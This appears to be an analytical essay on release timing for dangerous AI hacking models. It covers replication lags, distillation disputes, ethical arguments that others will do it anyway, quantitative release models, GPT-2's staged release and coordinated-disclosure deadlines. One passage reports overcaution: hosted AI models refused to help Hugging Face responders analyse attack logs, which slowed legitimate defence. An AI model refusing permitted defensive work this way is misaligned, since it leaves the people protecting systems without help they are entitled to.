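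On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That means between December 2026 and June 2027, or 8 to 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

Part of the forecast came true early. GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview on some tests before Anthropic made the forecast, although it was clearly weaker at writing exploits. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by 30 September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Lee and Barry's index supports a slightly weaker claim, with GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed with open weights in November, so the danger that worried Anthropic most arrived about a month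 before the forecast period began.

It is less clear that "many" companies have such models. The test results support counting OpenAI and Moonshot, and arguably Z.ai. Anthropic set no threshold for "Mythos-class", so people can reasonably disagree about which models qualify. Defenders who planned around nine months, the middle of the range, would have expected open equivalents in March 2027 and had about four months less to prepare than they expected.

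Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since made a forecast that will be easier to check. Martin quotes its assessment that the capabilities of today's most advanced closed models will probably be available in open-weight models in 2027. If the gap stays at four to seven months, that would happen between about April and July that year.

### Copying from a rival's outputs

One possible reason for the short lag is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can do this without stealing weights if it can use the other model. A holder that offers wider access may therefore give rivals more training material.

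In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In July President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and in September OpenAI made a similar accusation about its own models.

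Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI experts mainly replied that American officials had not shown evidence and that copyright does not cover a model's outputs. A Moonshot employee added that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, which left only 15 days to train a new model. China's Ministry of Commerce also denied the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

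The argument about timing is weaker than it sounds. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 had reached its score on public release by about 9 June, which would leave five weeks. A company can also add a rival's outputs late in training. Anthropic's February allegation concerned older Claude models. But none of this shows how much copying improved Kimi K3, and a large number of exchanges doesn't measure what Moonshot gained from them.

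The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a company training a model on Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens this explanation, because it matched Mythos 5 at hacking even though Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Moonshot probably had another way to improve. Blocking suspicious accounts may still delay competitors, but it probably won't stop them from improving by other methods.

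### The falling cost of catching up

How soon others catch up also depends on what they can afford. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both an open and a closed model solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Advertised prices include each company's profit or discount, so they are only a rough guide to the underlying cost. In the new network tests, AISI estimated that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

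Hardware requirements fall as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier. A capability that first requires a data centre may therefore be available on a good home computer within about a year, unless it depends on abilities that smaller models lack.

Training also gets cheaper, which lets more people try to reproduce a given capability, as outsiders did with GPT-2 within months of its announcement. Each new competitor adds a route. In the earlier example, three independent routes, each taking two years on average, gave an average wait of eight months. If falling costs raise the number of routes to twelve, the average wait from then on is two months, even though no competitor has become faster.

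## Whether "others will do it anyway" justifies release

A short replication lag suggests an argument for releasing a dangerous capability now. People often shorten it to "others will do it anyway", but the full argument has several steps:

- Others will soon have the capability, whatever the holder does.
- Withholding it therefore only delays its spread.
- The delay does little good, or costs more than it is worth.
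- Release is therefore permissible, or even the best choice.

If a release would change nothing, that might make it permissible, but it would not give the holder a reason to release. Anyone arguing that release is best must identify benefits that outweigh the harm of making the technology available sooner.

AI researchers used this argument in 2019 to defend publishing models that write convincing text. One was Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can study the threat. The team behind it argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, and that defenders needed to understand the attack (Shevlane and Dafoe, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020).

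### What a release changes

The marginal effect of a disclosure is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a way to assess this for misuse of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, works out the existing risk and the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk the open model would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For phishing emails, the assessor would first find out how many scammers already write convincing messages with other tools and how many of those messages email filters stop, then estimate what an open model would add.

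Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was too thin to do this properly for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that people disagreed about the risks partly because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. The lags that evaluators measured in 2026 fill part of the gap by showing how soon a comparable open model appears, but they don't show how many extra attacks it leads to.

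The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. A release may look harmless next to a model that a rival will publish next month, but dangerous next to what the public can use today. Comparing each model only with the best one already public can also hide how small increases in danger add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first.

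### Responsibility when somebody else would do it

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, by the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Glover finds this excuse hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. But the excuse also seems to cover far too much, since a hired killer could use it too, as somebody else will always be willing to do the killing.

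Glover distinguishes the excuse "my act makes only a small difference" from "my act makes no difference", and mostly rejects the first. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, if ten publications each bring an attack forward by a few days, each publisher is responsible for part of the result.

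Most disclosures make some difference, though a small one. If one person refuses the chemical weapons job, somebody else would take it at once and do the same work. But a rival may need months to catch up with the holder of an undisclosed technology, and that delay matters even if the capability would have spread eventually.

Sometimes an act makes no difference, and for those cases Glover rejects several common replies to the argument that others will do it anyway. One reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The answer depends on what "the same" means. If it means taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, everyone could do it and nothing would change. Acting on the answer can lead to disaster if the question leaves out what other people will do, as when a state disarms without considering how its rivals will react.

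Glover also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that an evil may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer as a result of one person's refusal to take part. He sees no unfairness in failing to do one's part if nobody else has to work harder as a result. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of course notes on the paper, objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad in itself, whether or not it burdens anyone.

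Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research, may influence colleagues and can campaign against such weapons without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A developer that publishes because its rivals might publish gives them the same reason to do so, while holding back makes it easier for others to hold back too. Where side effects are too small to matter, Glover accepts the excuse that others will do it anyway. Side effects are probably larger for a leading AI company, whose rivals watch it closely, than for an unknown scientist.

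Shevlane and Dafoe propose a stricter rule, under which researchers should disregard the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Glover's criticism applies here too. If others will publish regardless, a holder that follows the rule gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. The rule makes most sense in a small field where one developer's restraint can change what others do.

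Other philosophers have looked for something wrong in the act itself. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. Suppose two companies publish the same recipe for a weapon on the same day. Either publication alone would have caused the same harm, so neither made a difference, though the two together did. Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument in a draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that "the mistake was mine". *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues instead that the intentions of the people involved determine whether such an act is wrong. On that view, a company that published to help defenders might be less to blame than one that published to hurt a competitor, but this doesn't help a holder find the option that does least harm.

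Parfit's draft recommends weighing each possible outcome by its probability, rather than doing whatever is most likely to turn out best. Suppose a holder is 90 percent sure that a rival will publish the same capability in a week. In the other 10 percent of cases, nobody else will publish for two years. Publishing now brings the public date forward by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 104 weeks, or about 11 weeks on average, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. So a holder who is almost certain that others will publish soon can still do considerable harm, on average, by going first.

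### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publication helps an attacker only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. The most capable attackers may discover it for themselves, and the least capable may not know what to do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two to gain the most.

Which attackers a release helps depends on what the holder publishes. A scientific insight helps skilled attackers who would not have thought of it. Code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Ready-to-run exploit code helps people with almost no skill. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as states, because withholding affects them least.

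Disclosure benefits defenders if they did not already have the knowledge, a remedy exists and they can put it in place. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since the maker can usually write a patch and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Disclosure favors defenders even less in the case of nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

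Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks. They cited criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no patch can change. Software that detects fakes might help, but attackers can train their models to evade it. Big technology companies would have to build many of the defences, but they were also the defenders most likely to make the same discoveries themselves, so they had less to gain from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

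Defenders may gain more from access than the 2020 paper suggests. It was written with fake text and fake voices in mind, while many of the dangerous models of 2026 find software flaws, which defenders can repair. But a person who publishes one flaw creates work for one maintainer, whereas a public model can help attackers find thousands of flaws, each of which needs its own patch.

Withholding can also hurt defenders directly. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that the hosted frontier models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The restriction slowed down the staff it was meant to protect, and they finished the job with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is one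 incident, and a hosted service could instead offer vetted responders an emergency mode.

### Commey's model of who has to wait

Commey expresses these considerations as formulas. If the holder withholds a model, skilled attackers obtain a substitute at a constant rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ. In the illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 per year and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Defenders might be slower because they are unwilling to steal weights or buy access through shady intermediaries.

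The model first measures how much use each group gets from its substitute, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, the average discounted time with access is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey sets ρ at 0.35 per year. Under withholding, attackers then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, while immediate release would give each group the maximum, 1/ρ, or 2.86. Access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so withholding gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. This doesn't show that release would be better, because it compares only access and leaves out what each group does with the capability.

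The next calculation shows how much a release adds for each group by a chosen date, t years from now. If the capability is worth q to a group, the group would still lack a substitute at that date with probability e^(−λt), so release adds

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

The table applies the formula one year ahead. The first row uses the baseline rates with equal usefulness, and the other two use Commey's examples.

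| Situation | λ_S | λ_D | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, but the capability is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second row, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, because most defenders would have had a substitute anyway. In the third row, attackers gain more even though they are four times as fast. A holder therefore cannot justify release just by showing that attackers will soon catch up. It also has to know how long defenders would wait and how useful the capability is to each side.

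Commey then asks how fast attackers must be for broad release to beat controlled access. In a simple version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the advantage of broad release is

Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + (αq_S / ρ) × λ_S / (λ_S + ρ)

Here Ψ(0) is the advantage of release if attackers would never find a substitute, and it is often negative. The capability that attackers gain is q_S, and α is the harm they do with each unit of it. The last term grows as attackers get faster, because controlled access then protects people for less time. The two policies are equally good at the threshold rate

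λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0) / (αq_S)

The threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that αq_S is 1 and Ψ(0) is −2. Then θ is 0.7 and the threshold is about 0.82 per year, so broad release is better if attackers would need less than about 15 months on average to get a substitute. If casual misuse is worse and Ψ(0) is −3, controlled access is better even if attackers would have a substitute tomorrow, because faster attackers can add at most 1/0.35, or about 2.86, to the advantage of release. If Ψ(0) is positive, release is better however slow attackers are.

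Defenders also affect the threshold. Many independent maintainers may know their own software better than a few chosen companies do. The more useful their work is, the lower the threshold, as long as release reaches enough additional defenders.

The argument for release is strongest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because withholding then does nothing to stop that state. Even then, Commey finds that releasing the weights with safeguards is better only if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra casual misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time cost of an irreversible release.

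### Why the winning shares are not probabilities

Commey also built a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm, and used it to compare the four policies at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the speed of attackers and the severity of casual misuse. The table shows how often each policy was best, first with Commey's main ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones.

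| Policy | Share of settings won, main ranges | Share won, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Lasting controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6 percent figure is the share of tested settings in which safeguarded release is best, not the probability that it is best for a real model. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the policies compete, and spread the settings evenly across them. Nobody has shown that every setting is equally likely or that the true values lie inside the ranges. The shares also depend on how wide the ranges are. Widening them nearly doubled the share for controlled access, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7 percent.

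In this model, the case for keeping control depends more on casual misusers than on how soon skilled attackers catch up. Controlled access won 38.2 percent of the settings with the most casual misuse, but only 2.5 percent of those with the least. Its share varied less with attackers' speed relative to defenders, from 25.3 percent of the settings where attackers were slowest to 12.9 percent of those where they were fastest. Each group covers a quarter of the input's range.

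### Casual misusers

People who say that others will do it anyway usually mean states, rival companies or organised criminals, which can build, steal or buy a substitute. A small-time fraudster or a teenager who wants to break into a school's network cannot do that, and would not spend a year trying. Such people misuse a capability only if it is cheap and easy to get.

Commey sets casual misusers' rate of finding substitutes, λ, close to zero. The factor e^(−λt) is then close to 1, so release gives them almost the full value of the capability, whatever date the holder considers. At the baseline rates, a release adds 0.39 units for skilled attackers after one year, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for casual misusers. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore least accurate for casual misusers, who gain the most from release.

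Casual misusers may have to wait years for the capability, but only as long as nobody else publishes it. For them, "others will do it" has to mean that another developer will release the capability to the public or that someone will leak it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes one such leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. But each developer deciding whether to publish may be using the same argument. If they all publish because they expect one another to, the prediction comes true partly because they believed it.

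In 2026, comparable open-weight models often arrive within months, so casual misusers of AI may not have to wait long for one. If a public substitute would take six months on average to appear, and its chance of appearing on any given day stays constant until it does, there is a 61 percent chance that casual misusers will still lack one after three months, but only a 14 percent chance after a year. A holder that considers only the situation a year from now will conclude that release hardly matters, and overlook most of the harm it does in the first few months.

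Commey assumes that skilled attackers will remove safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some casual misusers. In the illustrative baseline, they prevent 62 percent of casual misuse and make defenders' work 13 percent less effective. So even a holder who is convinced that skilled attackers will soon have the capability anyway may have good reason to add safeguards or keep the model hosted.

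### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, four outside organisations studied misuse, detection and bias.

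Others tried to copy the largest model well before November. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, wrote on 6 June that he had trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it. Training had taken about a week on a cluster more powerful than OpenAI's, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. A week after announcing this, he decided not to publish the model.

By then Leahy knew his copy was much weaker than GPT-2. In *Addendum* he reported scores on three standard text-prediction tests, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. But he thought he could fix it and that others might use it as a shortcut.

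Leahy still stood by most of his earlier arguments for publishing. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, because he came to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and that the field needed a habit of respecting safety concerns before then. This is close to Glover's point about side effects. Publishing a weak copy would have made almost no direct difference, but it could have made the next developer less willing to hold back.

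Two master's students at Brown University chose to release their copy of OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the copy performed about as well as the original on most of its tests. The students published the weights after OpenAI released a smaller version in August but before it released the full model. They had no previous experience with language models and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that a great many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

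The students had shown that withholding the model would not stop a determined group for long. But they had built on Grover's published code and used computers that Google provided. Few casual misusers had $50,000 or a comparable grant. These people got access to the model because the students published it, and the students' success did not show that they would soon have had it otherwise.

Releasing the full GPT-2 model probably did little harm, because a slightly weaker version was already public. OpenAI reported a survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gain of only 0.19 points between the last two was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model in November. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without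 its help.

OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse". Solaiman and colleagues explain that the company had monitored online communities, including forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing the necessary code. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May.

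This suggests that withholding the larger versions prevented little casual misuse, since few people were misusing the smaller ones. It is weaker evidence about states and skilled criminals, whose activity OpenAI could not easily see. The report mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The evidence also does not show that casual misusers would have remained harmless with better tools. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages, and OpenAI warned that an easy-to-use interface could change that.

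Training costs later fell so far that withholding GPT-2 could not have kept it scarce. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by June 2024 anyone could train a comparable model from scratch for about $20.

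## How long a head start defenders need

A holder that does not publish immediately can give the capability to chosen defenders first. Their head start lasts from then until the holder releases the capability to the public or likely attackers get a substitute. The holder can therefore shorten the head start but cannot guarantee its length.

Toner's adaptation buffer, which lasts until the capability is widely available, is usually longer. It can begin before any defender has access, because a clear forecast is enough to start work. It also covers preparation that does not use the new technology. Toner's examples, offered as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations, are teaching infrastructure operators what attacks to expect, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

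Suppose a holder announces a hacking model in January and gives it to selected defenders in March. Criminals steal a copy in July, and a comparable model becomes public the following January. The head start lasts four months, from March to July, and the adaptation buffer lasts twelve, from one January to the next. A hospital can use the whole year to practise working without its computers. A browser maker that needs the model to find flaws in its browser has four months before criminals can use the model to search for them too.

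### The dispute over nonproliferation

Some people would rather prevent dangerous AI from spreading at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for this in roughly four steps:

- AI could let terrorists and small hostile states make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
- Attackers have the advantage in both fields, so giving everyone the same AI would not protect people.
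- Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
- States should therefore keep such AI away from these groups, as they do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. A cure for an engineered pathogen takes time to develop, and the pathogen spreads by itself in the meantime. Infrastructure software can go unpatched for years or decades because the system cannot be shut down, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome is easier to defend.

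They propose that governments license and track advanced AI chips, that companies protect model weights from thieves and their own staff, and that hosted models refuse dangerous requests from users who have not proved who they are and why they need help. States would also agree never to publish the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist.

Toner accepts that AI misuse could be catastrophic and that society is not ready for it, but rejects indefinite nonproliferation as the answer because the cost of reproducing any given AI ability keeps falling. Each year it becomes harder for a government to stop everyone from having a model that can, for example, help a novice attack a power grid. Limiting who can build the world's most advanced model is easier, because a government can watch a few enormous computing clusters.

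Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss some. Toner expects permanent control of AI to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

Defenders need time to install patches in hospitals and build vaccine factories, even if they have a better model than attackers. Some argue that defenders will always have the better model, so the spread of older ones doesn't matter. Toner thinks relying on better models could work in some cases, and counts it as one part of using the buffer.

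The evidence from 2026 supports Toner on hacking. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after about five months, and American companies could not have prevented this by guarding their own weights. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to keep capable models from rival superpowers, so their plan works only if those powers also refuse to publish them. Their case is stronger for biology, where the harm could be far greater and defences may take years to build, so even a delay could be very valuable.

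The two sides disagree less about temporary delay than about permanent control. Toner supports keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two.

Toner also admits that adaptation may fail. The buffer could be too short, infrastructure could be too hard to repair, or several new threats could arrive at once. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. The argument covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

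### How software researchers set a deadline

People who find software flaws have long given defenders a limited head start. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the details become public later. The hard part is deciding how long the finder should wait.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, explains why it sets a deadline for disclosure. For over a decade, its researchers had let software makers choose the date. Many patches took more than six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, evidence grew that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws.

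Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives a software maker 90 days to patch a flaw. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the patch. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, unless a patch is nearly ready. In that case, it may allow up to 14 more days and publish the details by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90.

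The deadline seems to have made companies fix flaws faster. By July 2025, they had fixed 95.5 percent of the 2,131 flaws the team reported in time. One company became 40 percent faster at responding over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team has made a few exceptions, such as allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

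*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses a mathematical model to study how long a software vulnerability should be kept secret. A coordinator sets the length of the secret period, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. In the model, the best deadline is long enough for the maker to produce a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

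A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a deadline can protect users better than publishing a flaw immediately or waiting indefinitely for a patch. In this example, a maker can produce a patch in 60 days under pressure but takes 200 days otherwise. Each day without a patch causes users 1 unit of harm while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may have found it themselves, and 10 units once it is public. Publishing immediately causes 600 units of harm over the 60 days before the patch. Waiting indefinitely causes 200 units, and a 60-day deadline causes 60, because the patch is ready by the time the flaw becomes public.

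A disclosure deadline sometimes exposes users before a patch exists. Google Project Zero argues that this happens rarely and helps attackers little, because most of its reports describe only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another way in. AI weakens this argument, because attackers now need less skill to turn a description or a patch into an exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case in which this took half an hour, when experienced specialists used to need days.

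AI also makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw while it is still secret. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, according to The Decoder, other people who had found it independently broke the embargo.

Coordinated disclosure is still used despite these pressures. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies it to flaws that the company's models find. The same reasoning can help the holder of a hacking model decide when to release it, but the timing matters much more because a public model exposes far more than one flaw.

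### A game between the holder, defenders and attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) represents the release of such a model as a game in which an AI company, a defender and an attacker play 48 weekly rounds.

1. The company chooses a window. The defender gets the new model immediately and the attacker gets it when the window ends. A window of zero means immediate public release. The company can also keep the model from both sides for the whole game.
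2. The defender and the attacker each take one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or, once a patch is out, study the patch to reconstruct the flaw.
3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. If it fails, the player can try again the next week. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds.
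4. Users install the patch at a steady rate, so all of them have it nine weeks after it ships. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.
5. The company weighs the defender's losses against the cost of delaying public release, and chooses the window with the best result.

Landolt and colleagues got the probabilities by having GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate weekly success rates from published test results. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates averaged 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for writing an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing it.

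If an action has a 31 percent chance of succeeding each week, it takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, weeks. Adding up the averages for the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw. This total leaves out the attacker's option of studying a patch.

| Who uses which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
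| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the full game rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Both work faster, but users still take nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more time to do damage. The defender's total losses fall only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. One unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that no user has patched. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker still has Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and losses fall to 9.47 units.

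Landolt and colleagues attribute the rise in attacks to the defender having more steps to complete, but success rates also matter. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch four weeks before the attacker has an exploit, on average, despite having more steps. With Mythos Preview, the attacker is three weeks ahead, because the panel judged that writing exploits had improved more than writing or testing patches. If a future model improved defence more than attack, giving it to both sides might reduce attacks.

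For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix. Compared with immediate release, it reduced the defender's losses by 3.48 units, while the company lost 1.2 units from the delay. With only one flaw, the best window was about 12 weeks.

### How far to trust the 168 days

The game supports giving defenders a head start more strongly than it supports any particular number of days. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with success rates drawn at random from around the panel's estimates. Some head start was still best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. But all five "experts" were the same language model, so their estimates may share errors that the random draws do not reflect.

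The length of the window depends on a delay cost of 0.05 units a week, which Landolt and colleagues assumed because no public data exist. A higher delay cost gives a shorter window. They also warn that a company may choose a shorter window than would be best for society, since it counts its own costs of waiting. They tested at most three flaws at a time to keep the calculation manageable, but a real hacking model can find thousands. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best window.

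Some of the game's simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. But the attacker loses nothing by attacking and cares only about doing damage, which makes them more dangerous than a real attacker.

The game's most important simplification for a holder is that the attacker cannot get a substitute during the window and uses the older model until the company releases the new one. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by only four to seven months on hacking, and 168 days is about five and a half months. If attackers need six months on average to get a substitute, with the same chance of success each day, they have a 60 percent chance of getting one within 168 days.

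### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey supplies a formula that includes this risk. Selected defenders succeed if they put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If both times are random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the probability of success is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the defenders' rate, s is the attackers' rate and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

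Suppose attackers need six months on average and defenders need 63 days, so s is 2 per year and m is 365/63, or about 5.8. For a 90-day window, t is about 0.25. The fraction is then 0.74 and the part in brackets is 0.85, which gives defenders a 63 percent chance of finishing first within the window. Attackers finish first in 22 percent of cases, and in the other 15 percent neither side finishes before the window closes.

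Lengthening the window to 168 days raises the defenders' chance of success to 72 percent. A longer window would add little, because by then there is only a 3 percent chance that neither side has finished. With no public release, the defenders' chance would be 74 percent.

The 63-day figure may be too optimistic. Landolt and colleagues took it from an industry average for fixing software flaws, but used it only for the time users take to install a patch. In their game, a defender with Mythos Preview first needs about 10 weeks to find the flaw and ship the patch, for a total of about 19 weeks. The table shows the defenders' chance of success at several speeds, assuming attackers always need six months.

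| Average time defenders need | 90-day window | 168-day window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 days | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| 63 days | 63% | 72% | 74% |
| 19 weeks | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| 1 year | 17% | 25% | 33% |

If defenders need a year on average, a 168-day window gives them only a 25 percent chance of success. In a more extreme case from Commey, defenders need two years and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and so does an endless one, to the nearest percentage point.

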